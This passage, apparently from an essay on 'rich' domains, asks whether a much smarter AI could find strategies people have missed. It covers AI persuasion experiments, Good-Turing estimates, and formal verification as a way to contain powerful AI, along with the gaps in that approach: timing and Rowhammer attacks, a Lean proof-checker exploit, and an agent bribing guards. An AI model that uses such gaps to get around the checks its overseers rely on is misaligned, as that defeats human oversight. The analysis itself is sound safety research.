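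AlphaEvolve works much like Thompson's genetic algorithm, except that a language model makes the changes. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, uses the model to rewrite some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user usually supplies.

Going from 49 multiplications to 48 saves about 2%, but the saving compounds on larger grids, because each entry of a 4 × 4 grid can itself be a grid. For grids of 4,096 × 4,096, the new method uses about 12% fewer multiplications if applied at every level. For an N × N grid, the number of multiplications grows as N^2.792 with the new method, compared with N^2.807 with Strassen's.

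Other methods have lower exponents, but they save work only on grids too large for any real computer. The best proven exponent has been about 2.37 for some years. It can't go below 2, because the answer has N² entries and a program has to write down each one. The exponent can therefore fall by at most about 0.37, and it may not be able to fall at all.

*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrote an optimisation program. Each version ran for about five hours before producing a new bound. The researchers recalculated their final bound in exact fractions so that rounding errors could not affect it. When the paper came out, they had not yet released the code others would need to repeat this check.

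Some records are easier to check. The Zarankiewicz problem is to fit as many 1s as possible into a grid of 0s and 1s so that no choice of a given number of rows and columns meets only in 1s. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) reports new bounds from a search modelled on AlphaEvolve. Anyone who has a grid from the search can count the 1s and test every choice of rows and columns, without trusting the program that found it. Readers can also check the 48-multiplication method by multiplying out its formulas. The AI-made refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, though, are long proofs and are still under review.

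A long-standing record is poor evidence that little improvement remains. In January 1995, mathematicians could prove that 29 moves were enough to solve any position of Rubik's Cube. Nobody improved on this until December 2005, when the figure fell to 28, and the minimum was later shown to be 20. An observer in 2004 could easily have taken nine years without progress as a sign that 29 was close to the best possible. Similarly, Strassen's record of 49 multiplications for the product of two 4×4 matrices lasted 56 years before it was beaten.

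Records can also keep improving when performance is already close to the best possible. The human record for solving the cube in the fewest moves fell from an average of 19.67 in 2025 to 19.33 in 2026, the smallest improvement possible with an average of three solves. As in the best-of-n model, the amount by which each record improves on the last is more informative than the number of records, but a run of small improvements may only mean that everyone is refining the same idea.

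### Handicaps

Chess players have an Elo rating, which goes up when they win and down when they lose. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, that player's expected score per game, with a draw worth half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A rating lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, 800 points gives 0.99, and 1,200 gives 0.999. Anderson and colleagues explain that few people ever have a rating above 2,800, and that by 2016 the best programs were already far stronger than the best people. When one side wins nearly every game, it takes a huge number of games to tell whether that side is ahead by 1,000 points or 1,500.

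Handicaps solve this problem by making the games closer. In chess, the stronger player starts without a pawn, a knight or a more valuable piece. In Go, the weaker player places several extra stones on the board before play begins. The handicap at which each side wins half the points measures how much material the stronger player's extra ability can make up for. The debate about returns to intelligence concerns a similar question, which is how large a shortage of other resources greater intelligence can overcome.

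The exchange rate can't hold for every handicap. A player left with only a king can never deliver checkmate under the rules of chess, so no amount of ability can win from there. Nor can a rating lead grow without limit in a game that perfect play draws. Suppose a person draws a share q of games against a perfect player and loses the rest. The perfect player scores 1 − q/2 on average, and its lead is

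400 × log₁₀((2 − q)/q).

If the person draws one game in ten, the lead is about 510 points, and no future program can increase it by playing more soundly. A program that sets better traps might still draw less often.

How well a stronger player copes with a handicap depends partly on how often the opponent faces positions where most moves are mistakes. In Anderson and colleagues' chess data, raising the share of possible moves that were mistakes by 20 percentage points affected amateurs' error rates more than a difference of 600 rating points did. Players rated 2,700 erred more often when 90% of the possible moves were mistakes than players rated 1,200 did when 30% were. An agent that can steer strong opponents into such positions may therefore beat them from a worse position, even if it could not force a win against perfect play.

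A handicap measures only the distance between two existing players, so it gives a lower limit on how much the weaker player could improve. It is also hard to translate into other domains. Knowing that someone can win at chess without a knight doesn't help us estimate how much money or laboratory time a scientist could do without.

### Persuasion

Yudkowsky's most frequent example of a rich domain is human psychology. Nobody knows the most persuasive thing anyone could say to a person, and nobody has proved a useful limit on how persuasive it could be. Researchers can still compare people with machines. If the machines do better, the gap between human performance and the best possible is at least as large as their lead.

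Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI, without being told which, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

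The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. The human persuaders also included the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

| Persuaders | Number of people | Shift in agreement compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
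|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's lead over the debaters is 6.0 points if we compare only conversations from the same experiment. In another experiment, 43 of the debaters had eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points, and none of the human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

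Much of this lead seems to come from volume. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words and began to reply in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limited AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted one. Across the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with the size of the effect, and the accuracy of the claims made little difference.

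This matters for measuring the returns to intelligence because the definition holds other resources fixed. If time and words count as resources, the AI had no measurable advantage over coached experts once both had the same amount. It did have an advantage if intelligence includes being able to write a well-organised page in seconds. The experiment doesn't settle which description is better, but it suggests that the AI won by doing something familiar much faster. It is weak evidence for the unknown ways of influencing the mind that Yudkowsky worries about.

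In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policy proposals again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text. People who are free to walk away, or who know the persuader, may respond differently.

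Earlier research seemed to show that persuasion was approaching a ceiling. For *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models of very different sizes write 720 messages on American political issues, then tested the messages on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they stayed on topic and wrote coherently, which leaves little to gain once a model does both. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar pattern, but adds that extra training can make a small model as persuasive as a much larger one.

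The 2024 experiment used single messages that the reader couldn't reply to, so its results don't contradict those from the later conversations. It showed diminishing gains from making models larger while the format stayed the same. It did not test other kinds of improvement, which could still bring large gains, so it could not show how far people are from the best possible performance.

The results still provide little information about V*. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of people. The upper limit of 100% comes from the definition of a percentage, not from anything we know about minds. The other 52% may have been impossible to persuade in 14 minutes, or a better argument that nobody has tried might have persuaded some of them.

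### Where headroom is small, large or unknown

People are at or near the best possible in tic-tac-toe, in long error-correcting codes and, with enough time, in solving Rubik's Cube in few moves. They are much further from it in difficult chess endings, and in solar power when designers can combine materials. People could be at least a few points more persuasive in text, and there is no known upper limit on persuasion. The limit for weather forecasts is uncertain.

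These cases are an unrepresentative sample of real problems. Finding an optimum or proving a tight bound requires knowing all the rules that matter, so most domains with precise figures are closed games or well-understood physics. Engineers may also have worked harder on problems with a known limit because they could see how much was left to gain. Small headroom in these domains is therefore poor evidence that headroom is small in politics or business, though the lack of a figure there is no evidence that it is large.

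A large gap in skill can also produce only a small gap in outcome. A perfect checkers player knows far more about the game than Tinsley did, but could not force a win against him from the opening if he avoided mistakes. A small advantage can make a large difference when many small effects add up or when the result is close. After several months, the AI's remaining lead over human persuaders was an average shift of 1.5 points, which would hardly matter in a single conversation. It might matter in a close referendum, but only if the AI could talk to a large share of the voters and a change in stated agreement carried over into votes.

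## How to tell a rich domain from a poor one

Most real domains have neither a known optimum nor a tight bound, so we have to judge how rich they are from weaker evidence. Once we have chosen a goal and decided which means count, the definition of richness suggests five questions:

1. Can we search the domain in full?
2. Does a proof or a well-tested law rule out the outcome we care about?
3. How far does the real system depart from the model behind that proof or law?
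4. What else does the system touch?
5. Are people still finding new kinds of strategy?

A full search settles what can happen within the rules. AISafety.info's *What is Vingean uncertainty?* points out that someone who memorised every possible game of chess could be certain that even the best program wouldn't beat them. (If they played Black, this would also require that White has no forced win, which nobody has proved.) People can memorise every possible game only for games much smaller than chess. Where a full search is impossible, a law can settle the question instead, as the laws of chemistry rule out any chemical recipe for turning lead into gold.

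A bound on paper may fail in practice because the model leaves out something about the system itself, such as the time a chip takes to compute, or because the system affects things outside the model. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives an example of the second. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. It is much harder to prove that the program's ordinary messages will never set off an unknown bug in someone else's database server, because the proof would have to describe every server the program might reach.

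### Do continuing improvements show that a domain is rich?

AISafety.info claims that a domain is "necessarily rich" if people keep discovering better strategies in it. This nearly follows from the site's definition, which requires only one of the two conditions for richness, because finding a better strategy shows that we didn't have the best one before. But the claim is false under Yudkowsky's definition, because a law may still limit how good any strategy can be.

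Suppose a physical law limits a design's score to 100, today's best design scores 50, and engineers halve the remaining gap every year. After ten years the score is 99.95. Better designs keep appearing forever, but all the later improvements together can add less than 0.05. Long error-correcting codes are already near such a limit. A smarter engineer might invent a surprising code, but it would save less than 1% of the power that the best simulated code uses.

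Shrinking gains are much weaker evidence that a domain is poor when no law explains them. They may mean only that one approach is reaching its limits, as happened with vacuum tubes before transistors. The law also has to cover every alternative that matters. For example, the limit for single-material solar cells did not apply to cells with two layers.

### How likely is the next find to be new?

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose several people search independently, and we sort their N finds into kinds. If n₁ is the number of kinds that turned up exactly once, then

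chance that the next find is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N.

Suppose security testers break into a company's network 200 times, and they use 30 of their methods only once. The estimate is 30/200, or 15%.

To see why, pick one of the 200 break-ins at random and suppose it happened last. Its method would have been new to the testers only if none of the other 199 break-ins used it, which is true of 30 of the 200. If the next break-in comes from the same kind of search, it should have about the same chance of using a new method. With so few methods seen once, the estimate could easily be wrong by several percentage points.

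The answer also depends on what we count as a kind. If every flaw in Firefox counts separately, all 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed after its search with Claude Mythos Preview were new. If we group them by type of mistake, perhaps none were, since Mozilla saw nothing that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Grouping by type seems more relevant to Yudkowsky's argument, which is mainly about new kinds of strategy. But it is better to choose the groups beforehand, because someone who chooses them afterwards can make almost any find look familiar. Different searchers must also be able to find the same things. Once Mozilla has fixed a flaw, nobody can report it again, which inflates the number of flaws seen only once.

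The method's main weakness here is that its estimate applies only to the searchers who made the finds. According to Mozilla's announcement, quoted in LWN's *Firefox*, elite researchers reason through the source code to find flaws that fuzzers (programs that bombard software with unusual inputs) can't find. Someone who had only the fuzzers' reports might see the same flaws over and over and estimate a nearly zero chance of finding a new one, even though the researchers could still find plenty.

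A smarter searcher may likewise look somewhere new. Suppose a share w of its break-ins use methods outside the old testers' reach, and the rest use the methods within their reach in the same proportions as before. The chance that its next break-in is new to us is then

w + (1 − w) × 15%.

If w is 40%, this comes to 49%. We can't estimate w from the 200 old reports. We could estimate it by letting the smarter searcher work on the same network and counting how many of its methods were new, but only if such a searcher exists.

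A low estimate therefore suggests that today's searchers are running out of new kinds of strategy, but it doesn't rule out that a smarter searcher would find more. A high estimate is stronger evidence because it shows that even our own search is unfinished, though it doesn't measure how valuable the new strategies would be.

### Making a domain poor on purpose

Engineers can also design a system so that they can prove what it will do. In formal verification, they write a precise specification and then prove that the program meets it, with a computer checking each step.

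The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code always follows its specification. They assumed that the hardware, the short sections in assembly language and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, were correct. Later proofs also cover the machine instructions on some processors, so users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler. Other proofs show that one program can't change another's data without permission, as long as the system is set up correctly.

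The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. This is the project's own account, but it suggests that the proof made the verified code a poor domain while the unverified code around it stayed richer.

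seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs take for granted:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- The hardware behaves as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Other devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every channel through which information could escape.

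The project acknowledges that the last assumption is false, because the proof doesn't cover timing. Paul Kocher's 1996 attack used timing. Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory, violates the assumption about hardware. Heiser (2026), a computer scientist at UNSW Sydney, therefore calls the kernel "bug-free in a strong sense (subject to assumptions)".

The project presents the list as an advantage because reviewers can concentrate on a few specific assumptions instead of thousands of lines of code. The list does help defenders see where surprises can still come from. But attackers can read it too, and verifying one part doesn't make the whole system safe. Anjana Rajan, a speaker at seL4's 2026 summit, warns in the programme that every component may behave exactly as proven while the system as a whole stays unpredictable.

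A test from April 2026 shows the same division. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes an attack on lean-zip, a file-compression program that AI agents had written and verified in the language Lean. One of its theorems states that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The blogger had an AI agent attack the program with 16 fuzzers, after removing the proofs so that they wouldn't discourage it. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the program's own code.

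It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in an unverified part that reads archive files. This part didn't check the size stated in a file, so a tiny file listed as containing several exabytes of data made the program run out of memory. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code for every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, but the computer's numbers start again from zero at 2⁶⁴. With n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum becomes 23, so the program may try to read an enormous amount of data into 23 bytes of memory. The theorem about compression was still true, but it assumed that the runtime worked correctly.

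Software that checks proofs can have such gaps too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines that made Lean accept an invalid proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The proof exploited a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For an extremely large starting position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled version returned the entire original. Together these implied that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything can be proved. The trick worked only in proofs that rely on compiled code. Lean lists that reliance as an extra axiom, so a careful reader could have noticed it, and the core proof checker was not at fault. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

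### Could proofs limit a superintelligence?

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending such proofs to powerful AI and the equipment it might misuse. Chips would run only code that comes with a proof that it meets a safety specification. Drones and DNA synthesisers would act only when given a proof. An untrusted AI could write both the code and the proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. People would have to understand the specification and the proof checker, but not the AI. A checker for the proof language Metamath takes only about 300 lines of Python.

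If this worked, it would be a strong answer to the argument from richness, because no amount of intelligence makes a false theorem true.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety requires proof. Gödel's completeness theorem states that if a statement holds in every possible world that fits a set of axioms, it has a proof from those axioms. Since computers have a finite number of states, they infer that a safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful AI may find out how. This is right for a finite machine whose rules we know completely, although the proof might be too long to write down. It doesn't carry over to a physical device, because the lack of a proof may mean only that our axioms leave something out, and the violation may occur only in worlds that fit the axioms but differ from ours. Even a proven property may fail in a real device, since the device may not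 fit the axioms.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is about this gap between devices and axioms. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not cause a failure in the software of the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. The proof did not cover the landing or a short circuit in the computer. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

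Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years, whereas one of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A commenter calls this unfair, because the proposal includes narrower guarantees, such as a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. A machine can check an order against a list of pathogens, but that guarantee wouldn't cover a harmful sequence missing from the list, which a smarter agent might design.

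Even a valid proof may not match the physical machine. Dickson writes that a buyer would have to confirm that the wiring agrees with the proof and that nobody has added a secret back door. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list tamper detection, trustworthy sensors and bounds on the error of physical models among the unsolved problems.

In his reply, Omohundro agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but draws a different conclusion. He argues that engineers don't have to verify every possible system, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. He also thinks the known laws of physics completely describe everything in ordinary human experience, so a proof could in principle rest on them. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), is less confident and warns that a safety proof might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised".

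Simplified models seem a bigger danger than new physics, since they were enough to hide the Rowhammer and Spectre vulnerabilities. One commenter on Dickson's post points out that someone who knew only the fundamental theory and had never seen an experiment couldn't predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. Engineers use measurements to help them choose approximations for each case, and a proof based on those approximations leaves out whatever they leave out.

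*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model doesn't have to be exact. A proof can rest on cautious claims such as "the temperature stays below 50 degrees", which can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. A proof can also bound the probability of an accident at, say, 1% instead of ruling the accident out. A monitor can compare the running system with the model and switch to a cautious backup if they disagree. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that someone still has to show that the model matches the world well enough.

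Cautious bounds help much less with quantities the engineers overlooked than with those they included. For example, a monitor that tracks only temperature won't detect a secret leaking through power use. Proofs therefore look most promising for small devices with precise goals, such as keeping a cryptographic key secret from an attacker with specified abilities, and least promising for goals such as "do no harm". Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any written specification of harm will be incomplete, and proposes using physical mechanisms to enforce limits. But engineers would still need an accurate model of those mechanisms.

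### Six cases

The table applies the five questions to six domains, each with a specific goal.

| Domain and goal | Can we search it in full? | Does a proof or law limit the goal? | Does the model match reality? | What else does it touch? | New kinds of strategy? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical tic-tac-toe: win | Yes | Yes, careful play always draws | Exactly, by definition | Nothing | No | Poor |
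| Chess at a real table: win by any means | No | Only for moves on the board | Poorly, since players and officials are people | The room, money, electronics | Unclear | Rich |
| Lead into gold: by chemistry alone | No, there are endless recipes | Yes, reactions leave the nucleus alone | Very closely | Little that matters | No | Poor |
| Verified program on a real chip: steal a secret | No | Yes, for the channels in the model | Partly, since timing, power use and faults may be missing | Other programs, devices, users | Yes, in hardware | Code poor, device disputed |
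| Drug discovery: cure a disease | No | Rarely | Roughly, since nobody can simulate a patient | The whole body, laboratories, regulators | Yes, such as gene therapy | Rich |
| Persuading a person: change a chosen opinion | No | No useful limit known | No complete model exists | Friends, money, news | Unclear | Probably rich |

The judgment about gold depends on the words "by chemistry alone". Similarly, a tournament official who cares only about legal moves might call chess at a well-guarded table a poor domain for practical purposes, but someone planning for an agent that could bribe the guards would disagree.

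Whether the chip running the verified program is a rich domain depends on the attacker. Someone who can only send it messages over a network has fewer options than someone who can hold it and measure its power use. Omohundro expects AI to make proofs about hardware easy and routine, whereas Dickson doubts that proofs will cover physical devices soon. They could therefore agree on every fact about today's chips and still disagree about whether engineers can make the next generation a poor domain.

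Some smaller problems within drug discovery are poor domains, such as finding the molecule with the highest docking score in a fixed library. But few specialists would claim to have listed every way of treating a disease. They are more likely to disagree about how much a smarter agent would gain from treatments they hadn't listed if each still needed years of trials.

Persuasion requires the most judgement to classify. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* states that human psychology is a rich domain, and no known proof or law contradicts this. But in the trials where AI out-persuaded experts, its lead seems to have come mostly from writing more and faster. This could be because people already know the main kinds of persuasion, or because the AI had learned from human writing and so was likely to search where people had already looked. Good and Turing's estimate can't distinguish between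 these explanations, because every persuasive message available to count so far comes from people or from programs trained on human writing.
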